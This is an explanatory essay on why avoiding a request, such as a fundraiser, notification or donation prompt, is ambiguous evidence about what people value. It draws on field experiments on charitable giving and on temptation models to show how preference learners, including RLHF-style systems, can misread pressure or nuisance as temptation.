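# Misreading the avoidance of requests when inferring what people value

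## What does avoiding a request tell an observer?

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they do. Economists do it with purchase records, friends do it when they choose a present, and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds do it for billions of users. The evidence is usually a choice of one thing over another, but requests give less clear evidence. A request, or ask, is any prompt that calls for an answer, such as a fundraiser at the door, a notification, a star-rating pop-up, a cookie banner, or a phone's permission dialog. People often take trouble to avoid requests, for example by staying quiet until the fundraiser leaves, unsubscribing from a charity's e-mails, or turning off all notifications on their phones.

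Someone who avoids a charity's request may dislike the charity, may be tempted to give more than they think wise, or may have no strong feelings about the charity but hate saying no to people. An observer who sees only the avoidance can't tell which. A fundraiser or a piece of software that settles on the wrong explanation will make bad guesses about what the person wants.

### How a preference learner works

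A preference learner is a person, a statistical model or an AI system that infers what someone values from what they do. It starts from an assumption about how people choose, then looks for the values that would make the observed choices likely.

The most common assumption is that people pick better options more often but don't always pick the best one. In the usual mathematical form, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's value to the chooser and β sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and when β is large people almost always pick the best option. With β = 1 and two options, people pick an option worth 1 more than the other about 73% of the time, and one worth 2 more about 88% of the time. Economists call this the logit model, and AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias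 in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making in its field, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on people's judgements of which output is better.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives an everyday example. Alice orders a boxed lunch that includes an eggplant sandwich. If that was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie and put up with the sandwich. The observer uses Bayes's rule to infer her preferences from her order, starting with some belief about how much she might like each item, then giving more weight to the possibilities under which her order was likely and less to the others.

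Some choices reveal much more about a person's preferences than others. Taking four candies, including X, over one different candy reveals almost nothing about whether someone likes X, because nearly anybody would do the same. Taking X alone over four other candies reveals a good deal. Jern and colleagues asked participants to rank 47 choices like these by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, and the rankings agreed well with the model's predictions. A choice helps an observer decide between two explanations only to the extent that it is more probable under one than under the other.

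To infer what someone values from a choice, an observer needs to know the options as well as the choice. Small children seem to grasp this. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) modelled an earlier experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. The children then chose, in two rounds, which of three toys the puppet liked. They picked the red disc an average of 0.96 times out of 2 when the box had held only red discs, and 1.67 times when red discs had made up only 18% of the box, although the puppet had done the same thing in both cases. Requests complicate this inference because they change the options. Before a fundraiser rings the doorbell, a resident can give nothing without refusing anyone, but afterwards giving nothing means saying no to a person on the doorstep.

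*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that when a chooser is still learning to choose well, how much an observer can recover also depends on the assumed model of choice. If the observer assumes only that the chooser gets close to optimal over time, they can infer the favourite action in each situation but, in general, not how the other options compare. If they assume Boltzmann rationality, they can also bound the error in the whole set of inferred values, because a noisy chooser sometimes takes the second-best option, and does so more often the closer it is in value to the best.

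Large commercial systems make cruder assumptions. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts in a feed. It adds the predicted probabilities that the user will like a post (weight 1), comment on it (3) and share it (10) to four times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for things like clickbait. The formula has no term for why a user would do any of this. Brown argues that such signals are a poor guide to second-order desires, the wants people endorse on reflection.

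### Three readings of avoidance

Behavioural researchers may find it most natural to explain avoiding a request as a response to temptation, a pull towards an option that the person, on reflection, would rather not feel. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an agent called Beth who wants to eat at a vegetarian cafe. The short route passes a donut store, and she knows she will go in if she walks past it, so she takes the long way round. A learner that ignored temptation would struggle to explain the detour except as a mistake or a preference for the longer walk.

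The donut example is persuasive partly because of what the audience already knows. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to judge explanations for routes like this one, avoiding temptation got the highest ratings for the detour, but the judges had already seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. Without that history, and if a noodle shop in the neighbourhood had closed, the same walk could also mean that Beth was heading for noodles and didn't know about the closure.

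A person may avoid a request because they dislike the thing requested, such as the charity or the data collection, or because they dislike being interrupted. Either can lead them to tap "turn off". KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in which 79% of respondents received no news alerts in a typical week, and 43% of that group had actively disabled them. Their reasons were that they got too many alerts or that the alerts were not useful. The first is mostly a complaint about interruption and the second is mostly a complaint about content. A publisher who sees only that alerts are switched off cannot tell whether to send fewer alerts or better ones.

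Recommendation feeds are a related case, though a recommended video is not quite a request. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used devices cloned from an account that had shown an interest in cooking. Two kept watching cooking videos, two signalled disinterest implicitly and two did so explicitly. Both kinds of signal led to fewer cooking videos, and the explicit kind brought the feed close to its non-personalised baseline. The test was small, with two devices per group, but the direction of the effect was clear enough. The devices were following instructions and had no motives, so the feed was responding to the signals alone.

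The third reading is social pressure, where the person avoids the request because saying no is unpleasant. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) models this in door-to-door fundraising. A resident who gives nothing in person feels the most discomfort, which shrinks as the gift grows and disappears once the gift reaches a certain size. A resident who is out feels none. Two groups therefore avoid the fundraiser. Some people would refuse and want to escape the discomfort. Others would give a small sum but would rather keep some or all of it. The second group gives when the fundraiser catches them at home but avoids the fundraiser when warned, so their donations are a misleading record of what they want.

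Pressure and interruption are easy to confuse in practice. DellaVigna and colleagues consider the rival explanation that people want to give but dislike the time a fundraiser takes up. Damgaard and Gravert (2016) do not try to separate the two in *The hidden costs of nudging*, their study of people unsubscribing from a Danish charity's e-mails. Their model combines guilt and perceived pressure with time and attention in a single "annoyance cost" for each message. This simplification is reasonable for finding out whether reminders make recipients worse off, but it does not help to show what recipients think of the charity.

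### A model of being asked

Four quantities put these readings on one scale. All are in dollars, and all belong to one person facing one request.

- The value of saying yes, g, is what granting the request is worth to the person, all told, with no one watching. It can be negative. If an app asks for $5 and the person values the good it would do, plus any pleasure in giving, at $3, then g = −2.
- The refusal cost, s, is the discomfort of saying no when asked. It measures social pressure.
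- The nuisance cost, n, is the cost of the interruption, whatever the answer.
- The urge, t, is the size of the temptation: how much more attractive yes feels at the moment of the request than the person considers it to be on reflection.

Leave the urge aside for a moment. A person who faces a request can say yes and get g, or say no and get −s. They take the better of the two, and they lose n either way. So

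value of being asked = max(g, −s) − n.

The baseline is not being asked, which is worth 0 if there is no other way to say yes. Many apps have a silent option, such as a donate button on a settings page, that lets people say yes without being asked. Where one exists, not being asked is worth more than 0 to a person who is glad to give, because they can still do so. The cases below assume there is no silent option.

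If the value of being asked is negative, the person would pay to prevent the request. The most they would pay is the avoidance price, which is then the value of being asked with the sign reversed.

When s = 0 and n = 0, the value of being asked cannot fall below zero, however much the person dislikes the cause, because they can refuse without discomfort. So dislike of the cause does not produce avoidance by itself. Avoidance requires some cost to hearing the request or refusing it, or else an urge. If pressure is the only cost, the avoidance price of someone who does not want to give is the smaller of two losses, the loss from saying yes and the discomfort of saying no. A very high refusal cost and a moderate one can therefore produce the same price.

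The formula assumes that people choose by their considered values, so it has to be changed for temptation. A tempted person chooses by g + t in the moment and is left with g afterwards. Economists have more careful models of temptation, but this crude version is enough to compare the motives.

### Four people, one price

This example has four invented users of an app that can ask for a donation. The figures illustrate a point about arithmetic and are not estimates of how common each type of user is.

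| | g | s | n | t | Answer if the app asks | Value of being asked | Avoidance price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | yes | −2 | 2 |
| Tom | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes | −2 | 2 |
| Nina | +1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | yes | −2 | 2 |
| Omar | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no | −2 | 2 |

Priya feels pressure to give. If she is asked, giving would leave her 2 worse off and refusing would leave her 4 worse off, so she gives. Being asked changes her payoff by max(−2, −4) − 0 = −2, so she would pay up to 2 to avoid seeing the request.

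Tom feels no pressure and does not mind the interruption. On reflection, he thinks donating is a bad idea for him, worth −2. When the request appears, he feels an urge worth 4, which makes giving feel like +2. He gives and regrets it, ending up 2 worse off than if the request had never appeared. If he foresees this, as Beth does with the donuts, he too would pay up to 2 to avoid the request. If he does not foresee it, he has no reason to avoid the request.

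Nina is glad to give, and the donation is worth +1 to her. She hates interruptions, and being interrupted is worth −3 to her. Being asked is therefore worth max(1, 0) − 3 = −2 to her.

Omar does not want to give (g = −1). He can say no without discomfort, but the interruption is worth −2 to him, so being asked leaves him with max(−1, 0) − 2 = −2. He would pay up to 2 to avoid the request. His low opinion of the donation doesn't affect this amount, which would be the same if g were −100.

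Suppose the app now offers a free switch that turns off donation requests. Turning requests off is worth 0 to each of the four types and leaving them on is worth −2, so under the earlier rule with β = 1 per dollar, each type flips the switch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), about 88%. A preference learner that starts by assuming the four types are equally common multiplies each quarter by the same 0.88 and, after normalizing, still assigns a quarter to each. Seeing ten thousand more users flip the switch would not change these estimates.

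A user for whom the request is worth +2 would turn it off only about 12% of the time, so avoidance is about seven times as likely from a user for whom it is worth −2. An observer who sees the request turned off can reasonably conclude that this user would rather not be asked, but can't tell which of these four cases explains why.

A learner that treats people's choices as less reliable does no better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a lower β in settings where cognitive biases probably distort judgement, so that suspect answers count for less. With β = 0.5, the probability of flipping the switch falls to about 73% for all four people. Lower confidence is a sensible response to noisy evidence, but here four different sets of values predict the same act, and none of the four people flips the switch carelessly.

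Many learners never weigh the types against each other. A single-motive learner explains all avoidance by one motive, such as temptation or dislike. In Bayesian terms, it gives that explanation a prior probability of one and every other explanation zero. Multiplying a prior of zero by any likelihood gives zero, so the learner keeps its explanation even when it gets better evidence, such as Omar's flat no to a request that did reach him.

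Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to identify people's motives directly. They criticize personal AI systems for recording what users do and ignoring why. Their own system connects observations from several days of computer use and looks for a motive that would explain them together. In their example, juggling administrative tasks suggests a habit of overcommitting if the user also volunteers for extra lab duties, but procrastination if the user also has a pile of unfinished urgent work. In their evaluation, on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's insights scored well above an existing method's on depth (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower on accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues do not consider this a sacrifice, but the drop still calls for some caution, because a deeper account of someone's motives is also more speculative.

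Their example does point to evidence that would help tell Priya, Tom, Nina and Omar apart. More records of the same switch in the same position will not distinguish them. An observer would need to see them in another situation, such as one where a donate button sits on a settings page and nobody asks them to give.

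## How do we know that people avoid requests because refusing is costly?

Economists have tested this by giving some people a way to avoid a request, usually for money, and comparing them with similar people who can't avoid it. Dislike alone gives people no reason to avoid a request they could refuse, so the economists look for people who give something up to avoid it, then try to rule out other reasons for doing so.

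### Paying to leave quietly

The simplest version uses the dictator game, in which one participant divides money with an anonymous stranger who must accept the division. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave students $10 to divide. After the students had written down a division, but before the strangers had heard about the game, the experimenters offered each student $9 instead. If a student accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

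This is a bad offer financially. A selfish student does better by keeping the whole $10, and a generous one does better by keeping $9 and giving $1. The exit saved no time either, but 20 of 61 students across two studies took it. Seventeen of them had just decided to give something away, and three had decided to keep everything.

The clearest evidence that refusing is costly comes from the three people who had already chosen to give nothing and then paid a dollar to keep the stranger from finding out. The other seventeen withdrew a gift they would have made without the exit.

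The second study included a private version of the game, in which any gift would arrive with a note describing it as an additional payment for the session, so the stranger would not know where it came from. Only 1 of 24 students took the $9 exit in this version, compared with 9 of 21 in the standard game. Some students might take an exit because they like having fewer choices, want to escape responsibility for the stranger, or think the experimenter expects it, but these reasons apply equally to the private game, so they can't explain the difference. Thirteen of the 24 students in the private game chose to give something, and none of them then took the exit. Dana and colleagues conclude that students took the exit mainly to avoid falling short of what the stranger would expect of them.

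They also sketch a formula for this motive. A person's payoff is the money she keeps, minus α times the gap between what she gives and what she thinks the stranger expects. Suppose she thinks the stranger expects $5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α, so her refusal cost is 5α. With α = 0.3, she would keep the $10 if she couldn't leave, but she would pay up to $1.50 to leave quietly. With α = 2, refusing would cost her $10, so she would give $5 if she couldn't leave, and she would pay up to $5 to leave. Both people take the $9. The experiment shows that leaving was worth at least $1 to about a third of these students, but not how much more some would have paid. The samples were also small and came from one university.

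Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) also let participants leave a sharing game. In a 2009 working paper, DellaVigna and colleagues describe the two sets of experiments as showing that people give substantially less when they can leave. Malmendier is an author of both the working paper and the 2012 study, so this is not an outside assessment.

Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Gaertner that found a similar pattern with no money at stake. A caller whose voice suggested that he was African American telephoned white Americans, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

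### A flyer on the doorknob

DellaVigna and colleagues tested their model of doorstep giving on 7,668 households in towns around Chicago in 2008. Fundraisers collected for a well-liked local children's hospital or for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob a day earlier with the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and fundraisers skipped the households that ticked it.

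The table combines the results for the two charities. The first column gives approximate shares of all households, and the others give the change in percentage points, adjusted for differences between fundraisers, dates and neighbourhoods.

| | No flyer | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and opt-out box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | −3.9 | −9.7 |
| Gave anything | 6% | −0.1 | −2.0 |
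| Gave $10 or less | 4% | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gave more than $10 | 2% | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Both flyers reduced the number of people who opened the door. The plain flyer had almost no effect on giving, probably because it helped willing donors be at home as well as reluctant ones be out. The box let people avoid the request with almost no effort, and about a tenth of households ticked it. With the box, giving fell by roughly a third, and nearly all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less.

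Dislike of the charities cannot by itself explain this fall. Someone who dislikes a charity and doesn't mind refusing will give nothing with or without a warning, so an opt-out box doesn't change the number of gifts from such people. Giving fell because some households that would have given to a surprise visitor avoided the visit when they could do so easily. Many of the others who ticked the box may still have disliked the charity, since most households would not have given anyway.

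DellaVigna and colleagues consider several other explanations. The flyer might have made the charities look less reputable, but that should have reduced large gifts as well as small ones. People might give to prove their generosity to themselves or others, but someone protecting that image would be unlikely to tick a box on their front door, where the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours can see it.

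Donors like Nina, who are glad to give but hate the interruption, are harder to rule out. They could avoid the visit and give by mail or online instead, but only one household in the sample did so, and it gave $25. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it is limited, because few people may bother to post a cheque for $5, and some of the pleasure of giving may depend on handing over the money in person.

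The results are also less certain for each charity separately. The drop in giving with the opt-out box is statistically significant for the two charities combined, but not for the hospital alone. Before the adjustments, households with the box gave to the hospital slightly more often than households without a flyer.

### What a refusal costs in dollars

To put a dollar value on avoidance, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much money affects whether people answer the door. They ran a second experiment in the same area, asking households to complete a survey that took either five or ten minutes. Some flyers offered $5 or $10 and others offered nothing. More people opened the door when the visit was worth more to them.

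The authors then estimated all the quantities in their model together. They estimated that each dollar of expected discomfort makes a person who has noticed the flyer about 4 percentage points less likely to open the door, and that about 34% of households noticed and remembered it. If refusing causes $3.75 worth of discomfort, people who plan to refuse and have noticed the flyer open the door about 15 points less often. Averaged over everyone who plans to refuse, the drop is about 5 points, close to what the fundraisers saw.

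The estimated cost of refusing is $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the out-of-state charity, though the second figure is only marginally distinguishable from zero. The paper's abstract rounds these to $3.80 and $1.40, and the 2009 working paper had $3.50 and $1.40. Refusing the hospital, the better-liked charity, costs more, which is one reason avoidance is a poor guide to what people think of a cause. The estimated cost of refusing the survey is higher still, at $6.20.

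These numbers assume that everyone has the same refusal cost for a given charity and that the discomfort disappears at a gift of $10. Changing the assumed spread of generosity across households moves the hospital figure between $2.42 and $5.00 and the other charity's between $0.75 and $2.36. A model with no refusal cost has a weighted error more than four times as large, and it can't explain why anyone would tick the box.

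The estimated costs of refusing may also include some dislike of the interruption itself among people who plan to refuse, because the model has no separate term for it. The estimates imply that the plain flyer should have lowered door-opening by about 4 points for the hospital but only 1.5 points for the out-of-state charity, which has a lower estimated cost of refusal. The observed falls were 4.0 and 3.7 points. An interruption that is equally unwelcome from either charity would help to explain why the falls were so similar. However, the 3.7-point figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so its difference from the predicted 1.5 could easily be chance.

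How hard it is to refuse may depend on circumstances. In the last wave of the study, during the financial crisis of autumn 2008, people gave less overall, and the opt-out box reduced giving by less than it had before. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that hard times made it easier to say no by giving people an acceptable excuse, but they add that the sample from that period is too small for firm conclusions.

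The estimates also suggest how often a donation misrepresents what the donor wants. The model implies that about three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but that only about half were better off because of the visit. The others include people who would happily have given $2 but felt they had to give $5.

All these figures describe how people feel about a visit when they read the flyer. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that someone may dislike the idea of giving while reading a flyer but enjoy giving when talking to a fundraiser, and the model then measures only the first attitude. Their experiment does not show which attitude the person would endorse on reflection.

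### Spoken and silent requests

If people avoid requests because refusing is unpleasant, a request that is harder to refuse should drive more people away, even if it also gets more people to give. *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) tested this at a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. The researchers placed Salvation Army volunteers, who ring a bell to collect donations for the charity before Christmas, at one or both of the two main entrances. In half of the sessions, the volunteers rang the bell and avoided eye contact. In the other half, they rang the bell, tried to make eye contact with each shopper, wished them a merry Christmas and said "Please give today."

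The spoken request raised the number of givers by 55% and the money collected by 69% when one door had a bell-ringer, and by 53% and 45% when both did. The silent bell-ringers had no clear effect on traffic, but the spoken request reduced the number of people using the two main doors by about 16%. With one bell-ringer, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have passed her went another way, which for some meant walking about 70 feet further. In an earlier version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues estimated avoidance of the spoken request at between 26.2% and 32.6%.

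The researchers acknowledge a serious flaw in the experiment. Shoppers could also enter through a side door marked for recycling, where nobody counted them, so Andreoni and colleagues inferred its use from the drop in traffic at the main doors. But traffic might have been lower because the spoken requests happened to fall in quiet hours. In 2013 the researchers returned and counted shoppers at the same times of the week with no bell-ringers. Traffic through the main doors barely differed between the hours that had been assigned to spoken requests and those assigned to silent ones.

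Including these later counts left the estimated avoidance about the same size but made the estimates less precise. The difference between a spoken and a silent request at one door was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.22). The effect on giving does not depend on the side door, and the evidence for it is stronger.

*Fair Weather Avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment at a large superstore and found avoidance again, but by only 4.5% of people entering the store. All three researchers from the original study took part, so the replication was not independent. The avoidance disappeared in very cold weather, which fits the model, since people should avoid a request only when facing it would be worse for them than taking the detour. Someone who counted how many shoppers avoided the bell-ringer on a freezing day might conclude that nobody minded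 him, even though refusing might bother them as much as ever.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one further check of *Avoiding the Ask*. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same 55% increase in givers. This confirms the calculation but did not test new shoppers. The atlas labels the outcome "mixed", which should not be taken as a failure to replicate.

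### Image, pressure and empathy

People might give at the Salvation Army kettle to look generous, or to feel that they are. Andreoni and colleagues argue that this can't explain why more people gave when the bell-ringer said "please give today." A shopper can look just as generous by giving to a silent bell-ringer, and the words add no new information about the Salvation Army. If people gave only to look or feel generous, they should have given about as often when the bell-ringer was silent.

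This argument works well for the credit people gain by giving, but less well for the embarrassment of refusing, because a shopper can more easily pretend not to notice a silent bell-ringer than one who has looked at them and asked. Andreoni and colleagues similarly noted in a 2011 working paper that missing a silent appeal is more believable than not hearing a direct one. The refusal cost includes this kind of embarrassment, so the finding does not rule it out.

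They explain the avoidance by empathy. A direct request stirs sympathy, and a person who knows this may use another door to prevent the feeling, much as a dieter avoids chocolate. They warn that avoidance need not show a lack of altruism, since someone who is easily moved has more reason to stay away than someone who feels nothing. They also say in the 2011 paper that their experiment cannot directly settle whether avoiders care too little or too much.

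They accept that a model based on social pressure also fits their results, provided that a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell. In the pressure account, the request makes saying no unpleasant, which is a higher s. In the empathy account, it tempts people to give more than they had planned, which is closer to a higher t. Either effect would increase both giving and avoidance.

The accounts make different predictions about what avoiders would have done if they had met the bell-ringer. A person who avoids an urge to give should often give when they can't avoid the request, as Tom does, while a person who only moderately dislikes refusing will avoid the request if they can and refuse if they can't. A rough calculation in the 2011 paper suggests that only about 5% of the avoiders would have given, compared with about 13% of shoppers at the second door, and the paper concludes that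 people were mostly avoiding having to say no. The calculation assumes that shoppers at the two doors were equally generous, and it relies on the inferred traffic through the side door, so it is suggestive at best.

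## What goes wrong when avoidance is read only as temptation?

Some people feel an urge to give but resist it, and because resisting can be unpleasant, they would avoid the request if possible and refuse it otherwise. Someone who hates saying no would do the same. Temptation could therefore explain why shoppers avoided the bell-ringer, even though Andreoni and colleagues' rough estimate is that few of them would have given. A preference learner that allows for unpleasant resistance can explain any avoided request by temptation alone. It can predict everyone's answer to that request correctly and still be wrong about what many of them want.

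### A model in which resisting hurts

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) describes a person who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian dish, but by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and try to resist. The model assigns a value to each menu, meaning the set of options she will face, and a longer menu can be worse than a shorter one.

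Each option has a considered value, u, which is what it is worth to her when she can commit to it in advance. It also has an urge, v, which is how strongly it pulls at her when it is available. Then

value of a menu = max(u + v) − max(v).

She chooses the option with the highest u + v, which gives the first term. The second term is the urge toward the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she chooses it. If she chooses it, the urge cancels out and she gets its considered value. If she chooses something else, she loses the difference between the urge toward the most tempting option and the urge toward the one she chose, which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control.

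Suppose the vegetarian dish has a considered value of 10 and no urge, while the hamburger has a considered value of 4 and an urge of 5. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 to her. At the restaurant that serves both, the hamburger's value and urge add up to 9, so she orders the vegetarian dish but loses 5 by resisting the hamburger, which makes that menu worth 5. If the urge were 8, the hamburger's total would be 12, and she would eat it and end up with 4. Keeping the hamburger off the menu is therefore worth 5 to her in the first case and 6 in the second.

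Gul and Pesendorfer show how to recover both sets of numbers from how a person ranks menus, but this takes many menus, including menus of lotteries. Someone watching a person avoid a request sees only one comparison, between being able to say yes and not being able to.

### One formula for two motives

A request adds "yes" to a menu that had only "no" on it. Let "no" have a considered value of 0 and an urge of 0. Let u now stand for the considered value of saying yes, and t for the urge to say it. Without the request, the menu is worth 0. With the request,

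value of being asked = max(u + t, 0) − max(t, 0).

Suppose t is zero or more, so the person either feels drawn to saying yes or feels nothing. The second term is then just t:

value of being asked = max(u + t, 0) − t.

Subtracting t from the larger of two numbers is the same as subtracting it from both and then taking the larger:

value of being asked = max(u + t − t, 0 − t) = max(u, −t).

The temptation formula, max(u, −t), has the same form as the pressure formula with nuisance left out, max(g, −s). A person who says no loses t in the effort of resisting if tempted, or s in discomfort if pressured.

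The tempted person and the pressured person also give the same answers. The tempted person says yes when u + t is above zero, which is the same as u being above −t. The pressured person says yes when g is above −s. For example, someone who values saying yes at −5 and has a refusal cost of 3 will refuse, and would pay up to 3 not to be asked. Someone who values it at −5 and has an urge of 3 to say yes will do the same. An observer could not tell them apart by watching them face this request or pay to avoid it, however many times they did so.

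The earlier example described Tom's temptation more crudely, because it assumed that resisting an urge takes no effort. His own numbers are the same under both versions because he gives in.

In charitable giving, the more familiar temptation is to keep one's money. This makes t negative in the formula, so max(t, 0) is zero and the value of being asked is max(u + t, 0), which is never negative. Someone who values giving at 5 and feels an urge worth 3 to keep the money will give, with some effort, and be 2 better off than if nobody had asked. If the urge were worth 6, they would keep the money and be exactly as well off as before. They might feel guilty about keeping it, but that guilt is a refusal cost, which a temptation-only learner's model does not include.

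A temptation to be selfish gives people no reason to avoid a request. When a temptation-only learner sees someone avoid one, it has to infer that the person is tempted to say yes (t > 0) and thinks that saying yes is a bad idea (u < 0), since max(u, −t) is negative only when both are true.

If a learner reads avoidance only as temptation, it must suppose that people who avoid a charity's request feel an urge to give. That makes some sense, and it is close to the empathy explanation that Andreoni and colleagues offer. The same reading is much stranger for other kinds of request. The learner must suppose that someone who installs software to block cookie banners feels an urge to share their browsing data, and that someone who turns off rating pop-ups feels an urge to rate apps.

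Checking the theory's main assumption, which Gul and Pesendorfer call Set Betweenness, would not expose the mistake. It requires that if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. For a pressured person with a negative g, a menu with only "no" is worth 0, and a menu with only "yes" is worth g, since there is nothing to refuse. The combined menu is worth max(g, −s), which is never above 0 or below g. Their choices therefore satisfy the assumption even though they feel no temptation.

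### What the learner concludes about the four people

Suppose a temptation-only learner has better evidence than most real systems. Its data record that Priya, Tom, Nina and Omar would each pay exactly $2 to avoid the app's donation request, and how each answers when it appears.

For the three who say yes, the value of being asked equals their considered value u, so the learner sets u at −2 and infers an urge of at least 2, enough to outweigh it. Omar says no, so for him the value of being asked equals −t, where t is his urge. The learner therefore sets Omar's urge at 2 and his considered value at −2 or lower.

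| | True value of saying yes | True urge | Inferred value of saying yes | Inferred urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 or more |
| Tom | −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 or more |
| Nina | +1 | 0 | −2 | 2 or more |
| Omar | −1 | 0 | −2 or less | 2 |

The learner is right about Tom, who is tempted. It also gets Priya's value right, but it attributes her giving to an urge she doesn't have. If the app has a silent option, such as a donate button on a settings page, the learner predicts that the same urge will lead her to use it. She won't, because nobody is asking her for anything there.

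The learner could avoid this error by assuming that the urge arises only when a prompt appears. It would then correctly predict that Priya ignores the button. But an urge that only a request can trigger is very hard to tell apart from social pressure, so the temptation explanation would lose much of what made it different.

The error about Nina is worse because the learner gets the sign wrong, concluding that she regrets giving when she is glad to give. It correctly predicts that she will use the donate button, but it would count each gift as a lapse. Omar merely dislikes pop-ups, but the learner infers that he has an urge to donate and resists it. It also infers that he values donating at −2 at most, when the true value is −1.

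These errors matter most when the learner acts on them. The usual way to help a tempted person is to remove the tempting option or lock it, for example with a one-day wait. The table compares the value to each person of keeping the current prompt, removing the donation option, and stopping the prompts but keeping the button on the settings page.

| | Prompt appears | Donation option removed | No prompt, button kept |
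|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | −2 | 0 | −2 if the button tempts him, otherwise 0 |
| Nina | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Omar | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the option is better than the prompt for everyone, so a company that tried it would see good results and might conclude that its theory was right. But Priya and Omar would have been equally well off if the company had just stopped the prompts, and Nina loses a way to give that she would have liked to use. Priya would also be fine with a prompt she could ignore without discomfort, but that would not help Tom.

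Whether removing the button is better overall depends on what tempts Tom. If the button tempts him, the four people's total is −1 with the button and 0 without it. If only prompts tempt him, the total with the button is +1. Stopping the prompts and letting each user decide whether to lock the button does at least as well as keeping or removing it, as long as Tom knows he needs the lock.

### Learners that look for inner conflict

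Some researchers have designed learners to account for people doing things they would rather not do. These learners are more careful than the temptation-only learner above, but none of them represents the discomfort of refusing.

Evans and colleagues describe Beth, who takes a long route to avoid a donut store, and Alice, who doesn't foresee the problem. Alice takes the short route to the vegetarian cafe and ends up eating donuts. Their model explains both by hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d days away loses value in proportion to 1/(1 + d). Under this rule, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes. Similarly, a donut becomes harder for Alice to refuse as she gets closer to it.

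Their program considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, how erratic they are, and whether they foresee their own lapses. It then applies Bayes's rule to the observed route. In one test, someone went to the donut store twice and took the detour to the cafe once. The program put the probability that this person preferred the cafe at 0.59, despite the visit count, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have had little reason to take the detour. Of 50 human judges, 54% also chose the cafe, but with a margin of error of 7 points, that is barely distinguishable from an even split.

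Like a donut store on the way to somewhere else, a prompt puts donating one tap away, while the button on the settings page is several taps away. Suppose that Priya gives whenever the app prompts her, never uses the button, and one day goes into the settings to turn prompts off. The program would probably treat her as another Beth, who enjoys giving in the moment, regrets it afterwards and takes a detour to avoid it. Steep discounting could even explain why she ignores the button, since she would have several chances to reconsider before reaching it. The program can also allow for mistaken beliefs, different tastes and random error. But its model includes no other people, so no amount of data could lead it to infer that Priya finds it hard to say no.

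However, when Evans and colleagues showed only a single detour and withheld the person's history, both the human judges and the program favoured mistaken beliefs and differences in taste over temptation as explanations. The program did so because temptation explains a detour only if the cafe is somewhat better than the donuts, but not so much better that the person could walk past the store without giving in.

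Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. They apply the same idea to someone reading posts on a platform. An impulsive part of the user, which they call system 1, moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. A deliberate part, system 2, decides whether to open the platform, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

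Four numbers describe the user's situation. Each post is worth v̄ on average while the user still wants to read, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. After each post, there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p, which they call moreishness, that a post draws the user on to the next one regardless. The expected value of a visit is

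(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part is the benefit from the posts the user wants to read, and the second is the harm from the posts they read afterwards because they can't stop. If the total is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5. Without moreishness, a visit lasts two posts on average and is worth 4. At p = 0.5 it lasts three posts and is worth 3, and at p = 0.8 it lasts six posts and is worth nothing. If p rises above 0.8, the user quits. A platform that judged its content by time spent would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey."

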